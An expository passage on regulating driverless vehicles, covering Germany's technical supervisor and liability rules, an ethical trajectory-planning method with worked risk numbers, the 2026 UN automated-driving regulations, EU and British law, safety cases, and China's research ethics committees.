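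Germany lacks an agency like the NTSB, which weakens its review after crashes. When the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash, it had approved neither the car nor its maker. In Germany, the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal vehicle authority, grants the operating permit and also checks vehicles on the market. If a crash exposes a fault that the KBA overlooked, it would have to investigate its own decision.

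The rules on handover to a driver have a separate origin, a bill on Level 3 driving that the government introduced in February 2017. Its provisions let the driver turn away from the road and require the system to ask for a takeover with "sufficient" time in reserve. They also require a record of when the system was in use and when it asked the driver to take over, which is close to the commission's rule on logging. The bill was introduced before the commission reported, so the resemblance between the two does not prove influence.

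### How the technical supervisor works

Section 1d defines the technical supervisor as the natural person who can switch the vehicle off during operation and approve driving manoeuvres for it. A company cannot fill the role itself, because it is not a natural person. Within its approved area, the vehicle must be able to drive without manual intervention or constant monitoring, so the supervisor does not have to watch the road as a safety driver does.

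Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle can pass only by crossing a solid white line, which traffic law forbids. The procedure for this situation has five steps.

1. The shuttle puts itself into a minimal risk condition, which German law defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor, such as driving around the lorry, and sends data from which the supervisor can judge the situation.
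3. The supervisor assesses the proposal. Section 1f lets the supervisor release it only if the data are good enough for that assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. Otherwise the shuttle stays where it is.
4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the shuttle checks it and must refuse if it would endanger people.
5. The shuttle carries out the manoeuvre and continues the trip by itself.

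Shi and colleagues count a person's approval of a manoeuvre as remote assistance. The person decides while the vehicle is stationary, so a slow answer mainly delays the passengers.

The fourth step legally requires something that American companies have only promised. It might not have stopped the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent gave it a wrong answer, because software that cannot interpret the bus's signals may detect no danger in a clear lane. Asking the supervisor to approve a specific manoeuvre, with pictures, is still safer than asking a yes-or-no question about the bus, because the supervisor can see what the answer will allow.

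The supervisor must deactivate the automated driving function without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary. The vehicle has to give that signal early enough for a person to act, and then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Passengers can also switch the system off at any time. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian will probably not signal anything, so the supervisor cannot be relied on for emergency braking.

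The Act requires the vehicle to maintain a sufficiently stable radio link that is protected against intruders. If the link breaks or someone gains unauthorised access, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition on its own. The Act sets no numerical limit on the link's delay, but this matters little for a supervisor who approves manoeuvres while the vehicle is stationary.

One weakness is in the definition of the minimal risk condition. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco because it tried to reach a better place to stop. A German vehicle must also look for the safest possible place, and the supervisor's review begins only once it has stopped. After a defect, the ordinance limits the vehicle to walking pace with hazard lights on, except during the initial braking. This limit would have helped in San Francisco only if the vehicle had detected a defect, but Cruise's software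 at first classified the collision as a side impact.

### After the vehicle has stopped

Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result. A vehicle without ordinary driving controls may leave that condition only if the supervisor initiates the change. If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle manually until the defect is properly repaired.

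This law is unusual in requiring someone to review a machine's decision soon after it is made. Reviewing a series of unnecessary stops could reveal a sensor problem before it causes a crash. But the duty covers only stops, so the supervisor has nothing to review when a vehicle drives past a hazard without detecting it.

The investigation also takes time. If each of the 1,593 stops that Waymo counted in the San Francisco blackout had been a minimal risk condition and required five minutes of investigation and paperwork, supervisors would have needed about 133 working hours. The ordinance partly allows for this, because when a stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed immediately and the supervisor investigates later from the stored data. But removing hundreds of vehicles at once also takes people, and the provisions on supervisors set no minimum number of supervisors per vehicle.

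### Who may do the job

The ordinance asks for more than a driving licence. A technical supervisor must have:

- a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the manufacturer on the vehicle in question
- a licence for that class of vehicle
- a record that shows they are reliable, with no more than three points in the official register

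California requires a remote assistant to have only a valid licence and company training. The German standard suits part of the work, since an engineer can better judge whether a sensor fault makes it unsafe to continue. It is less relevant to recognising a school bus or understanding a police officer's gestures, where driving experience and practice with remote images probably help more.

The ordinance softens the requirement by letting supervisors use helpers, who need three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade instead of an engineering qualification. At least once a year, the manufacturer must train them and give them a practical test that includes simulated faults. Helpers with a driving licence may release manoeuvres. A large operator could therefore employ a few engineers and many helpers to watch the screens. This would make the system affordable, but the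 legally responsible person might not be directly involved in most decisions.

German law names a trained person who answers for the vehicle, which comes closer to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition than a company's general assurance that humans are involved. Whether the role works in practice depends on how many vehicles and helpers one supervisor has to oversee. With too many, the supervisor may become a moral crumple zone despite having an engineering degree.

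### The keeper and the manufacturer

The *keeper* is the person or company that runs the vehicle, and may differ from its manufacturer. The keeper appoints the supervisor and provides the rooms and computer systems for the work. When applying for permission to use an area, the keeper must also prove that a supervisor will be able to switch the vehicle off and release manoeuvres there at all times. If this is no longer the case, the authority must revoke the permission.

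Each day before operation starts, the keeper must arrange a test drive, followed by checks of the brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors. The vehicle also needs a full inspection every 90 days and an official roadworthiness test every six months. The staff responsible for this work must have technical qualifications.

The manufacturer must analyse hazards, produce a safety concept and an operating manual, and supply a catalogue of test scenarios. The KBA selects some of these scenarios for its own checks. The manufacturer must also give emergency crews a way to disable the automated functions safely after an accident. The KBA can demand access to the software and its algorithms. This lets public officials examine the rules by which a vehicle weighs risks, which a passenger or supervisor could not do from video.

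Any change to an approved vehicle needs the KBA's approval before use. In the United States, Waymo released software in August 2025 that made some cars drive around stopped school buses. A German review might have found the fault before release, but only if someone had thought to test that situation. The same rule would have delayed Waymo's correction in November, leaving the faulty software in use for longer.

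State authorities decide where the vehicles may run. They must be satisfied that the vehicle can handle the proposed roads and will not add significantly to the ordinary danger of local traffic. They can attach conditions at any time, such as an initial ban on carrying passengers. An official who knows that children cross a certain road at 8 a.m. can therefore restrict the vehicles there at that time. The school district in Austin sought a similar restriction when it asked Waymo to stay away during school bus hours.

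Manufacturers and keepers both have duties over data. The version of the Act that went to the Bundesrat (2021), the chamber that represents the federal states, requires manufacturers to explain the privacy settings in plain language and to enable keepers to store the prescribed data. Privacy protection can hinder later investigation, because keepers must delete maintenance and inspection reports after six months. Anyone examining a crash therefore has to secure them early. The NTSB, for example, needed more than six months to complete its report on Tempe.

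### Who pays after a crash

Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper from the parliament's research service, explains how liability is divided.

| Party | Basis of civil liability |
|---|---|
| Keeper | Liable without fault for damage from operating the vehicle, except in cases of force majeure, which usually excludes technical defects |
| Technical supervisor | Liable for at least negligent breach of a legal duty; no presumption of fault |
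| Manufacturer | Liable for product defects, and for its own negligence under general law |

After a crash in Germany, an ordinary driver must disprove fault, but an injured person who sues the supervisor must prove what the supervisor did wrong. This is fair to the supervisor, who sees only what the vehicle sends. The victim can still claim compensation directly from the keeper's insurer, because the keeper is liable whether or not the supervisor was at fault. The Act also doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury to €10 million.

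The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages find that this is difficult in practice, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the vehicle's data. If recovery fails, the keeper's insurer bears the cost of the manufacturer's mistake, and the manufacturer has less financial reason to prevent further mistakes.

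The Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged only the safety driver, shows why compensation should not depend on blaming the nearest person. Under German civil law, victims receive compensation before blame is settled. Prosecutors can still charge a supervisor whose negligence contributes to a death.

### Remote driving is a separate job

A technical supervisor does not drive the vehicle. The 2022 ordinance lets people outside the vehicle steer it only at walking pace and from within six metres. This is useful for moving a disabled shuttle off a crossing, but not for running a service.

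Germany adopted a separate ordinance on remote driving in July 2025, and it took effect that December. Separate rules for supervisors and remote drivers make sense, because a delay on the link that would hardly matter to a supervisor can cause a collision when someone is steering remotely. A company that uses both would have to make clear at all times which role a staff member is performing, much as the commission demanded for drivers and automated systems.

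### Almost five years without a permit

The KBA told the parliamentary research service on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in Germany had an operating permit for Level 4. Self-driving vehicles were running on a trial basis in many German cities. Volkswagen, with its ID. Buzz AD, and Mercedes-Benz, with an S-Class, were aiming to start robotaxi services for business customers during 2026.

Trials cannot yet show how well the supervisor's role works, because a company testing a driverless function must keep a technical supervisor on site to monitor the vehicle constantly. That job is closer to a safety driver's than to that of a remote supervisor, who responds from an office when a vehicle requests help. Trials therefore raise the same problem of attention that Uber faced in Tempe, but they do not test the staffing and workload problems of remote supervision.

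Studies and companies reviewed by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages mostly attribute slow adoption to the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards. A manufacturer that builds vehicles to Germany's requirements may not be able to sell enough of them abroad. Companies have an interest in asking for easier market access, but BMW and Mercedes had little success with Level 3 even after getting approval, so legal permission alone is not enough to create a market.

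### From a legal rule to a choice of path

The software has to turn the law's priorities into movements long before a supervisor sees anything. The 2022 ordinance requires a vehicle to recognise people, animals and objects around it, weigh the risks to all of them, predict what they will do and choose a suitable manoeuvre, but it gives no formula for weighing the risks. The vehicle must assume that a moving vehicle can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared, so a car ahead travelling at 50 km/h could stop in less than ten metres.

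Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich proposed one in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023). A *trajectory* is a path together with the speed at each point. For each trajectory the car could take, the planner estimates the risk to each person:

**risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens**

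It then compares the trajectories under five principles. It tries to minimise total risk, give priority to the worst-off person, treat people equally, consider who is responsible for the danger, and keep risk below an acceptable maximum.

The planner draws on *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), in which an expert group advising the European Commission made 20 recommendations. The group proposed that vehicles distribute risk fairly throughout their driving, so that their behaviour in an unavoidable crash follows from the same principles. It did not prescribe who should be the victim in a dilemma. It also wanted vehicles to reduce the inequality between well-protected road users and vulnerable ones such as cyclists. This approach avoids part of the German commission's difficulty, because the programmer sets general limits on risk instead of deciding what happens to the man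 on the hillside.

An invented example shows how the principles can conflict. A car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The passing car can stay close to the cyclist (trajectory A) or move towards the oncoming car (trajectory B). Harm is scored from 0 for no injury to 1 for death.

| Person | Risk on trajectory A | Risk on trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 2% × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.8% × 0.5 = 0.004 |
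| Driver of the oncoming car | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.001 | 2.5% × 0.2 = 0.005 |
| Passenger in the automated car | 0.5% × 0.2 = 0.001 | 2.5% × 0.2 = 0.005 |
| **Total** | **0.012** | **0.014** |
| **Highest individual risk** | **0.010** | **0.005** |

A planner that minimises total risk chooses A. One that protects the worst-off person chooses B, which halves the highest individual risk and spreads the danger more evenly, but increases total risk by a sixth. In real traffic, slowing down and waiting behind the cyclist until the oncoming car had passed would often be better than either option.

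### Who chooses the weights

A planner that uses both principles has to decide how much each counts. Suppose it gives total risk a weight of *w* and the highest individual risk a weight of 1 − *w*:

**cost = w × total risk + (1 − w) × highest individual risk**

With these numbers, the two trajectories score equally when *w* is about 0.71. The car stays close to the cyclist if *w* is higher and moves away if it is lower. An engineer who raises the weight from 0.7 to 0.75 therefore makes a moral decision, though it may look like routine tuning.

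This is a serious objection to calling such a planner ethical. Geisslinger and his colleagues can reply that every planner contains such a trade-off, and that theirs at least lets others inspect it. They also released their code. The reply is convincing only if someone with authority inspects the weights. The German commission wanted an independent body to review public guidance on how to program automated vehicles, and the KBA's right to see algorithms would let it do some of this work. Neither the Act nor the ordinance's requirement to weigh risks specifies which weights the KBA should accept.

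The estimates of harm are also uncertain, and in the example they matter as much as the principles. The two principles disagree only when the harm to the cyclist, set at 0.5 in the example, is between 0.25 and about 0.67. Below that range both favour A, and above it both favour B. A car can measure its own speed well, but it cannot predict how a particular cyclist will fall. The commission wrote in 2017 that technology could not yet assess the effects of an accident reliably, and calculating harm to three decimal places may give the false impression that this problem has been solved.

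Older people tend to suffer worse injuries in the same collision, so including a pedestrian's age would improve the estimate. But the car would then treat people differently because of a personal characteristic, which German law (section 1e(2)) forbids when lives are unavoidably at risk. Giving cyclists extra protection is easier to defend because it is based on their lack of a surrounding car body rather than on who they are. It may still conflict with the commission's condition that software reduce everyone's risk equally, since trajectory B makes the cyclist safer and both motorists less safe.

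Cars distribute small risks every time they pass a bicycle, and a fleet may do so thousands of times a day. Another common objection, that true dilemmas are too rare to deserve this effort, is therefore weaker when applied to the planner, though it is a good reason not to judge a vehicle by its answer to the hillside case. Geisslinger and colleagues accordingly examined their principles in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios instead of a few famous dilemmas. Such simulations can show how different principles shift risk between road users, but they cannot establish that the resulting distribution is fair or that the estimated probabilities match those on real roads.

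In the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, the software incorrectly estimated where the pedestrian was or would go, so even a planner that gave pedestrians absolute priority would have made little difference.

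## The UN, EU and British rules: review before a vehicle is approved

Germany's vehicle authority examines a driverless vehicle before anyone may run it in regular service. In 2026 the United Nations finished two sets of rules that could spread this kind of advance review to most large car markets. But the manufacturer gathers most of the evidence and writes the argument based on it, so the quality of the review is limited by how well officials can check both.

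### Two UN texts for two kinds of country

Europe and Japan require type approval before a design goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The UN has a treaty for each approach. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, while those in the 1998 agreement write *global technical regulations* that each country then adopts into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under the 1998 agreement, have largely the same technical requirements.

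The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties voted for the global regulation, including China, the EU, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and three abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the forum's papers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country that votes in favour should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, but may decline if it notifies the forum in writing and gives its reason.

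Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected it to take effect in about a month. The regulation will cover cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles, and unlike Regulation 157 it is not limited to lane keeping on motorways.

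### What the manufacturer has to show

Both texts require that an ADS pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Neither standard has a numerical threshold, as the law firm Sidley noted of the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets each manufacturer explain how it compares the ADS with a human driver. The manufacturer may use a reference driver, such as a model of how fast an attentive person reacts, or examine whether the car behaves as a careful driver would. Under the guidance, neither approach is presumed to be better.

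The choice can decide whether a car passes. Waymo's car in Santa Monica compares well with the attentive driver in the company's model, who would have hit the child at a higher speed. But an assessor who looked at the car's behaviour might fail it for driving too fast past a school at drop-off time.

The manufacturer also needs a *safety management system*, the processes by which it finds and controls risks from design until the vehicles are taken out of service. The authority must verify that the company's safety policy states its principles, recognises the risks, describes who is responsible for safety and gives evidence of commitment. An auditor can check much of this on paper. One proposal would make the guidance even less demanding by replacing the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a check that training plans exist. Uber had a training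 course in 2018 but rarely checked what its safety drivers did.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes a *safety case* that brings everything together as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car avoids people who cross away from a crosswalk. The argument would explain how the software recognises them and predicts their movements, and the evidence would be test results. Uber could not have supported that claim with the software it was testing in 2018. But a safety case exposes such a gap only if somebody thinks to make the claim or an assessor notices that it is missing.

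Evidence must come from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. A late amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each simulation. That would matter for a simulation like Volvo's re-creation of the Tempe crash, which assumed perfect sensors. Draft guidance adds that test participants should resemble the vehicle's future users and not be limited to engineers.

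Definitions also affect what gets tested. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether this change would require a car to respond to insects, and the group postponed the decision.

| Stage | What people review | Who reviews it under Regulation 185 |
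|---|---|---|
| Development | How the company manages risk | The manufacturer, then the approval authority or a technical service working for it |
| Application | The safety case and the credibility of the tests | The approval authority or technical service |
| Confirmatory tests | The car's behaviour in selected scenarios | The approval authority or technical service |
| Use on the road | Recorded data and reports of dangerous events | The manufacturer, then the approval authority |

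Assessors run their own *confirmatory* tests, which sample the manufacturer's evidence but cannot repeat all of it. They use the system description and the safety case to help choose scenarios, and may test the car at or beyond the edge of its operational design domain. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

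An official in the country where the cars drive may have less power than the table suggests. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft belonged to every approval authority or only to the one that grants an approval. Britain's representative answered that they belonged only to the granting authority, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A city having problems with a fleet might then depend on officials in another country to use those powers.

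### Recordings and reports after approval

Each vehicle must carry a data storage system. An amendment proposed in May 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs specified images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. California sets no minimum for what test vehicles must record after a collision, so the UN interval would be much more useful for a crash like Cruise's. If the impact with the pedestrian had counted as the event, the images would have shown only the first five of the roughly seven seconds in which the car dragged her before stopping.

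Manufacturers must also monitor and report on their vehicles. They can count crashes and injuries, or look for precursors such as near misses. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the European Commission presented a test of such precursors in October 2026. Researchers used recordings of ordinary American drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to test how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832.

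These are good scores, and near misses are common enough to reveal a fault before it kills someone, but the data came from human drivers. Both measures depend on where other road users are and how they are moving. A car that calculates this wrongly, as Uber's did, might show a safe margin while heading for a pedestrian.

### Features with and without a fallback user

The regulations divide features into ADSF-1, which may hand the driving to a fallback user, and ADSF-2, which do not rely on one. ADSF-1 resembles Level 3, and ADSF-2 resembles Level 4. Either may have to reach a *mitigated risk condition*, the UN's new name for a minimal risk condition.

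An early explanation suggested that a lower standard of stopping might be enough for one of them. SAE International objected and proposed that both must aim to stop in a safe place and obey traffic rules, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). This seems right, because an unconscious fallback user can't take over any more than an absent one can.

The new rules are less specific about the handover than Regulation 157. In late September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, proposed that the new texts also require warnings to intensify and films on the car's built-in screen to switch off. They also wanted the texts to state more clearly when the handover begins, and to require ADSF-1 features to stop the car if too little time remains for a person to take control.

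The adopted text judges whether the user is ready partly by where the person is looking. The group would also require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover, since an appropriate response is better evidence of readiness than a glance.

### Remote staff, mostly left for later

In May 2026, weeks before adoption, the drafting group listed remote assistance among the subjects that the first versions did not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The April draft of Regulation 185 used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only *remote termination*, an order from outside that disables the automated features until someone withdraws it, according to a paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. The listed changes between that draft and the final version concern fallback, data recording and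 editorial matters, and none defines remote assistance.

The text also refers to "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". According to an early version of the guidance, the drafters had not agreed on definitions of these terms. They later considered replacement wording, reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that wording, both terms mean that the ADS receives support with a tactical decision, such as whether to pass an obstacle, while it continues to perform the whole driving task.

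A manufacturer may therefore build its safety concept around remote staff without meeting any dedicated UN standard for how many there are, how they are trained or how accurately they answer. An assessor reading the safety case can still ask about all three, but has no agreed figure to require the company to meet.

Britain proposed four categories in October 2026: remote termination, remote fleet management, remote assistance and remote driving. Fleet management covers observing vehicles without driving them, the separate monitoring role that Shi and colleagues wanted to abolish. Britain would settle the vocabulary first, then consider new duties. One of these would govern what an ADS does when it expects remote support and gets none. Had such a rule existed before San Francisco's blackout, Waymo might have prepared a better response than having its vehicles wait in intersections. The next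 drafting group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. In the United States, NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter in new voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027.

### From a traffic rule to a test: yielding to an ambulance

A driverless taxi in a British town shows how an approval under these rules might treat one duty.

| Step | What it could contain |
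|---|---|
| Traffic rule | Let an ambulance pass, obey traffic signs, and avoid stopping on a bend or braking harshly near a junction |
| Claim | The taxi detects ambulances and makes way in time on every type of road it may use |
| Scenarios | Ambulance from behind in a queue, from a hidden side street, towards the taxi on a narrow road, or with its siren off |
| Evidence | Thousands of simulated encounters, track tests with a real siren, and recordings from public roads |
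| Assessor's check | A combination the company did not rehearse, such as two ambulances arriving one after the other |
| In-service report | Encounters in which the taxi blocked or delayed an ambulance, with recordings |

The first row comes from Britain's Highway Code. German law requires other traffic to clear the way at once, so a manufacturer cannot reuse the British claim unchanged in Germany. The remaining rows are illustrations, not wording from the UN texts.

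If the taxi travels at 50 km/h and an ambulance comes up behind at 80, the gap closes by about 8.3 metres each second. The taxi has 12 seconds to find a place to pull in if it detects the siren at 100 metres, and less than four if it detects it only at 30. Koopman estimates that a remote person may need 45 seconds to understand a complicated scene, far longer than either.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises guidance the drafters considered, under which the automated driving system itself is always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles. The guidance would delete examples that had relied on remote intervention. For instructions from police and other road safety agents, a separate British proposal would let manufacturers use remote staff or allow the officer to drive the vehicle. The difference makes sense when the officer is standing beside a stationary car, because the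 car can wait for an answer. There is less time when a police car signals with its lights for a moving taxi to pull over.

Reporting is the weakest step. A taxi can delay an ambulance without a crash, and its own log may record a successful stop. In July 2026 the drafters removed wording about the choice of stopping place from their guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition. They postponed the question of collisions caused by a badly chosen place to the next phase. The ambulance crew are the people most likely to know about a delay, so a manufacturer that wants complete reports would have to ask the emergency services for theirs.

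### The EU: an oversight rule that stops short of cars

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a general rule that *high-risk* AI systems must be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), override the system and bring it to a safe stop. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's degree of autonomy.

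A driverless shuttle could meet parts of this through a passenger's stop button or a remote supervisor, but nobody could override its choice of path in the last second before a collision.

Article 14 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including those on vehicle approval, from most of the Act. Articles 107 and 109 amend two of the vehicle laws so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes certain detailed rules on AI safety components under those laws. Because the Commission only has to take the requirements into account, it can choose a form of oversight that suits a moving vehicle, but it can also do very little.

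The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay does not directly affect approved cars, because those duties never bound them.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the working rules for driverless vehicles. It defines a *remote intervention operator* as a person outside the vehicle who may carry out the tasks of an operator on board, where the manufacturer's safety concept provides for one. Those tasks include activating or deactivating the ADS, asking it to stop safely and confirming a manoeuvre it proposes. The operator must not drive the vehicle. Passengers must be able to call the operator, and cameras must show the operator the inside and surroundings of the vehicle. The regulation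 does not require operators to have an engineering qualification like Germany's, and it does not limit the number of vehicles per operator.

A French decree divides the role further between an operator, who carries out remote interventions, and a supervisor, who verifies that staff follow the procedures, according to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's infrastructure and mobility department. The supervisor's job then includes looking for wrong decisions, if they examine the decisions themselves as well as the paperwork.

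The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but did not change the definition of the remote operator. It removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type, but so far only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Under that limit, a fleet the size of Waymo's in early 2026 would take two years to register as a single type. The regulation's stated reasons mention UN regulations but not the AI Act, whose duty to take Article 14 into account was not due to apply until August.

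The valet parking rules are unusually concrete. They limit cars to 30 km/h and require them to avoid every collision with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. The tests include a person, of the smallest size the system must detect, placed behind curves and on ramps. They also check whether the car yields at junctions. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the criteria for passing. The operating manual must name who is responsible for each task.

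Exact tests suit a car park, where speeds are low and space is limited, but a list of tests is harder to write for a city street. When the Commission drafted the 2022 rules, the ETSC, the safety council that later sought changes to the UN text, objected that the tests focused on other vehicles and didn't cover pedestrians and cyclists enough for urban use. The objection fits what happened in Tempe and San Francisco, where the software misjudged people on foot.

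### Britain: a car nobody has to watch

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives Britain its own authorisation scheme alongside type approval. The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needs its driver's constant attention, such as a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), therefore cannot qualify as self-driving.

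A *Statement of Safety Principles* will guide these decisions. The minister must frame the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make British roads safer overall. British criminal law already uses almost the same standard to decide whether someone has driven dangerously. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone.

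The government called for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and plans to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The statement of principles must go before Parliament first. Until it takes effect, the "careful and competent driver" standard has little detail.

The Act divides responsibility among three parties.

- An *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for whether the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally.
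- A *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. While the feature is engaged, this person has immunity from offences that arise from the way the car drives. The immunity ends if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed runs out. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance.
- A *licensed operator* runs journeys that have no user-in-charge and must detect and respond to problems during them.

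The immunity protects a person from becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for driving that was out of their control. It would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, since a safety driver's job is to monitor the car. The protection is weakest at the end of the handover period, when a person who is legally in control may not yet understand the traffic around them. How well it works depends largely on whether the authorisation gives them enough time.

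A licensed operator's legal duty includes detecting problems, which goes beyond answering the cars' requests. The licence requirements will determine how much watching that involves.

Two other provisions address failures seen in the United States. A company commits an offence if it gives the authorities false safety information or withholds information they require, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offence could cover conduct like Cruise's silence about the dragging. The Act also provides for separate inspectors, which Germany does not have. They investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without assigning blame.

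### Whether a company should argue its own case

All these systems depend on safety cases or something close to them. Safety cases are attractive mainly because they can fit technology that changes quickly. *UN automated driving regulation*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a move from prescriptive rules to a more flexible model based on outcomes. Engineers also know what to prepare for when a test is fixed. Uber's car might have passed a test with a pedestrian on a marked crossing and still failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path. A good safety case has to explain why the chosen tests cover the roads where the car will drive.

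Review before approval also leaves a record of who claimed what. If a company states that remote staff will answer within ten seconds, and cars then wait 20 minutes during a blackout, officials can compare the claim with the result and ask the person who approved the claim to explain. This puts into practice the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system and answer for it.

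A weakness of this approach is that the company writes the argument. It chooses the claims, the human driver it compares itself with and most of the tests, and its staff may be looking for reasons to believe that the product is safe. In military aviation, a British Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the dangers it should have revealed.

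The assessor should catch this, but may lack the means. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that Regulation 185 has no provision for assessing some of its requirements. In a paper, Britain and its vehicle approval agency also considered approving an ADS separately from its vehicle, and warned that a supplier might withhold information from the vehicle's manufacturer. Japan raised a deeper problem with *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. Assessors can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and investigators may be unable to reproduce a failure or find its cause.

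Results from millions of kilometres of driving are strong evidence about common situations but much weaker evidence about rare ones, such as a pedestrian lying beside the car after a collision. For a rare situation, somebody has to foresee the danger and ask for a test. This limits how far a manufacturer could argue that officials do not need to understand every calculation if the results are good.

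Fixed tests and safety cases work better together than either does alone. The test list sets a minimum that no company can avoid by argument, and the safety case has to cover what the list omits. The EU's parking rules come close to this combination, because the authority sets the criteria for passing and can order additional scenarios. On public roads, an assessor would also need access to the company's raw data, enough engineers to examine it and the freedom to refuse approval. The UN texts require the company to produce a safety case, but national authorities have to provide their own staff to assess it.

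## China's ethics review of driving research, and reviews elsewhere

Approval authorities examine vehicles that their makers consider finished, but the public may face risks earlier, when a company first tries unfinished software on ordinary streets. China's rules for reviewing research at that stage let a committee refuse or stop a project on ethical grounds. In other countries, the bodies most like these committees usually lack that power or do not deal with commercial road tests.

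### How a Chinese committee decides

The basic rules took effect on 1 December 2023. The science ministry's notice lists ten issuing bodies, including the industry and education ministries. *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out the procedure.

Companies, universities and research institutes that work in artificial intelligence, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if their research touches "sensitive" areas of ethics, a term the Measures do not define. An organisation whose committee cannot do the work must commission another one in writing. Review is compulsory for research on people or laboratory animals, and for projects that involve neither but may endanger life, health or public order. This last category can include testing a car near pedestrians,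 even though they are not participants in a study.

The project leader submits the research plan, an assessment of its ethical risks, measures to control them, an emergency plan, the source of funding and a declaration of conflicts of interest. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It must usually review an approved project again within 12 months, and it can suspend or end the project.

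A committee needs at least seven members, including technical experts, people with a background in ethics or law, and people from outside the organisation. At least five members must attend, and two-thirds of those present must agree. The Measures do not specify how many members must be outsiders, so if a company fills five of seven seats with its own staff and everyone attends, those five can approve a project against the votes of both outsiders. The company also pays for the committee, though it must let the committee work independently.

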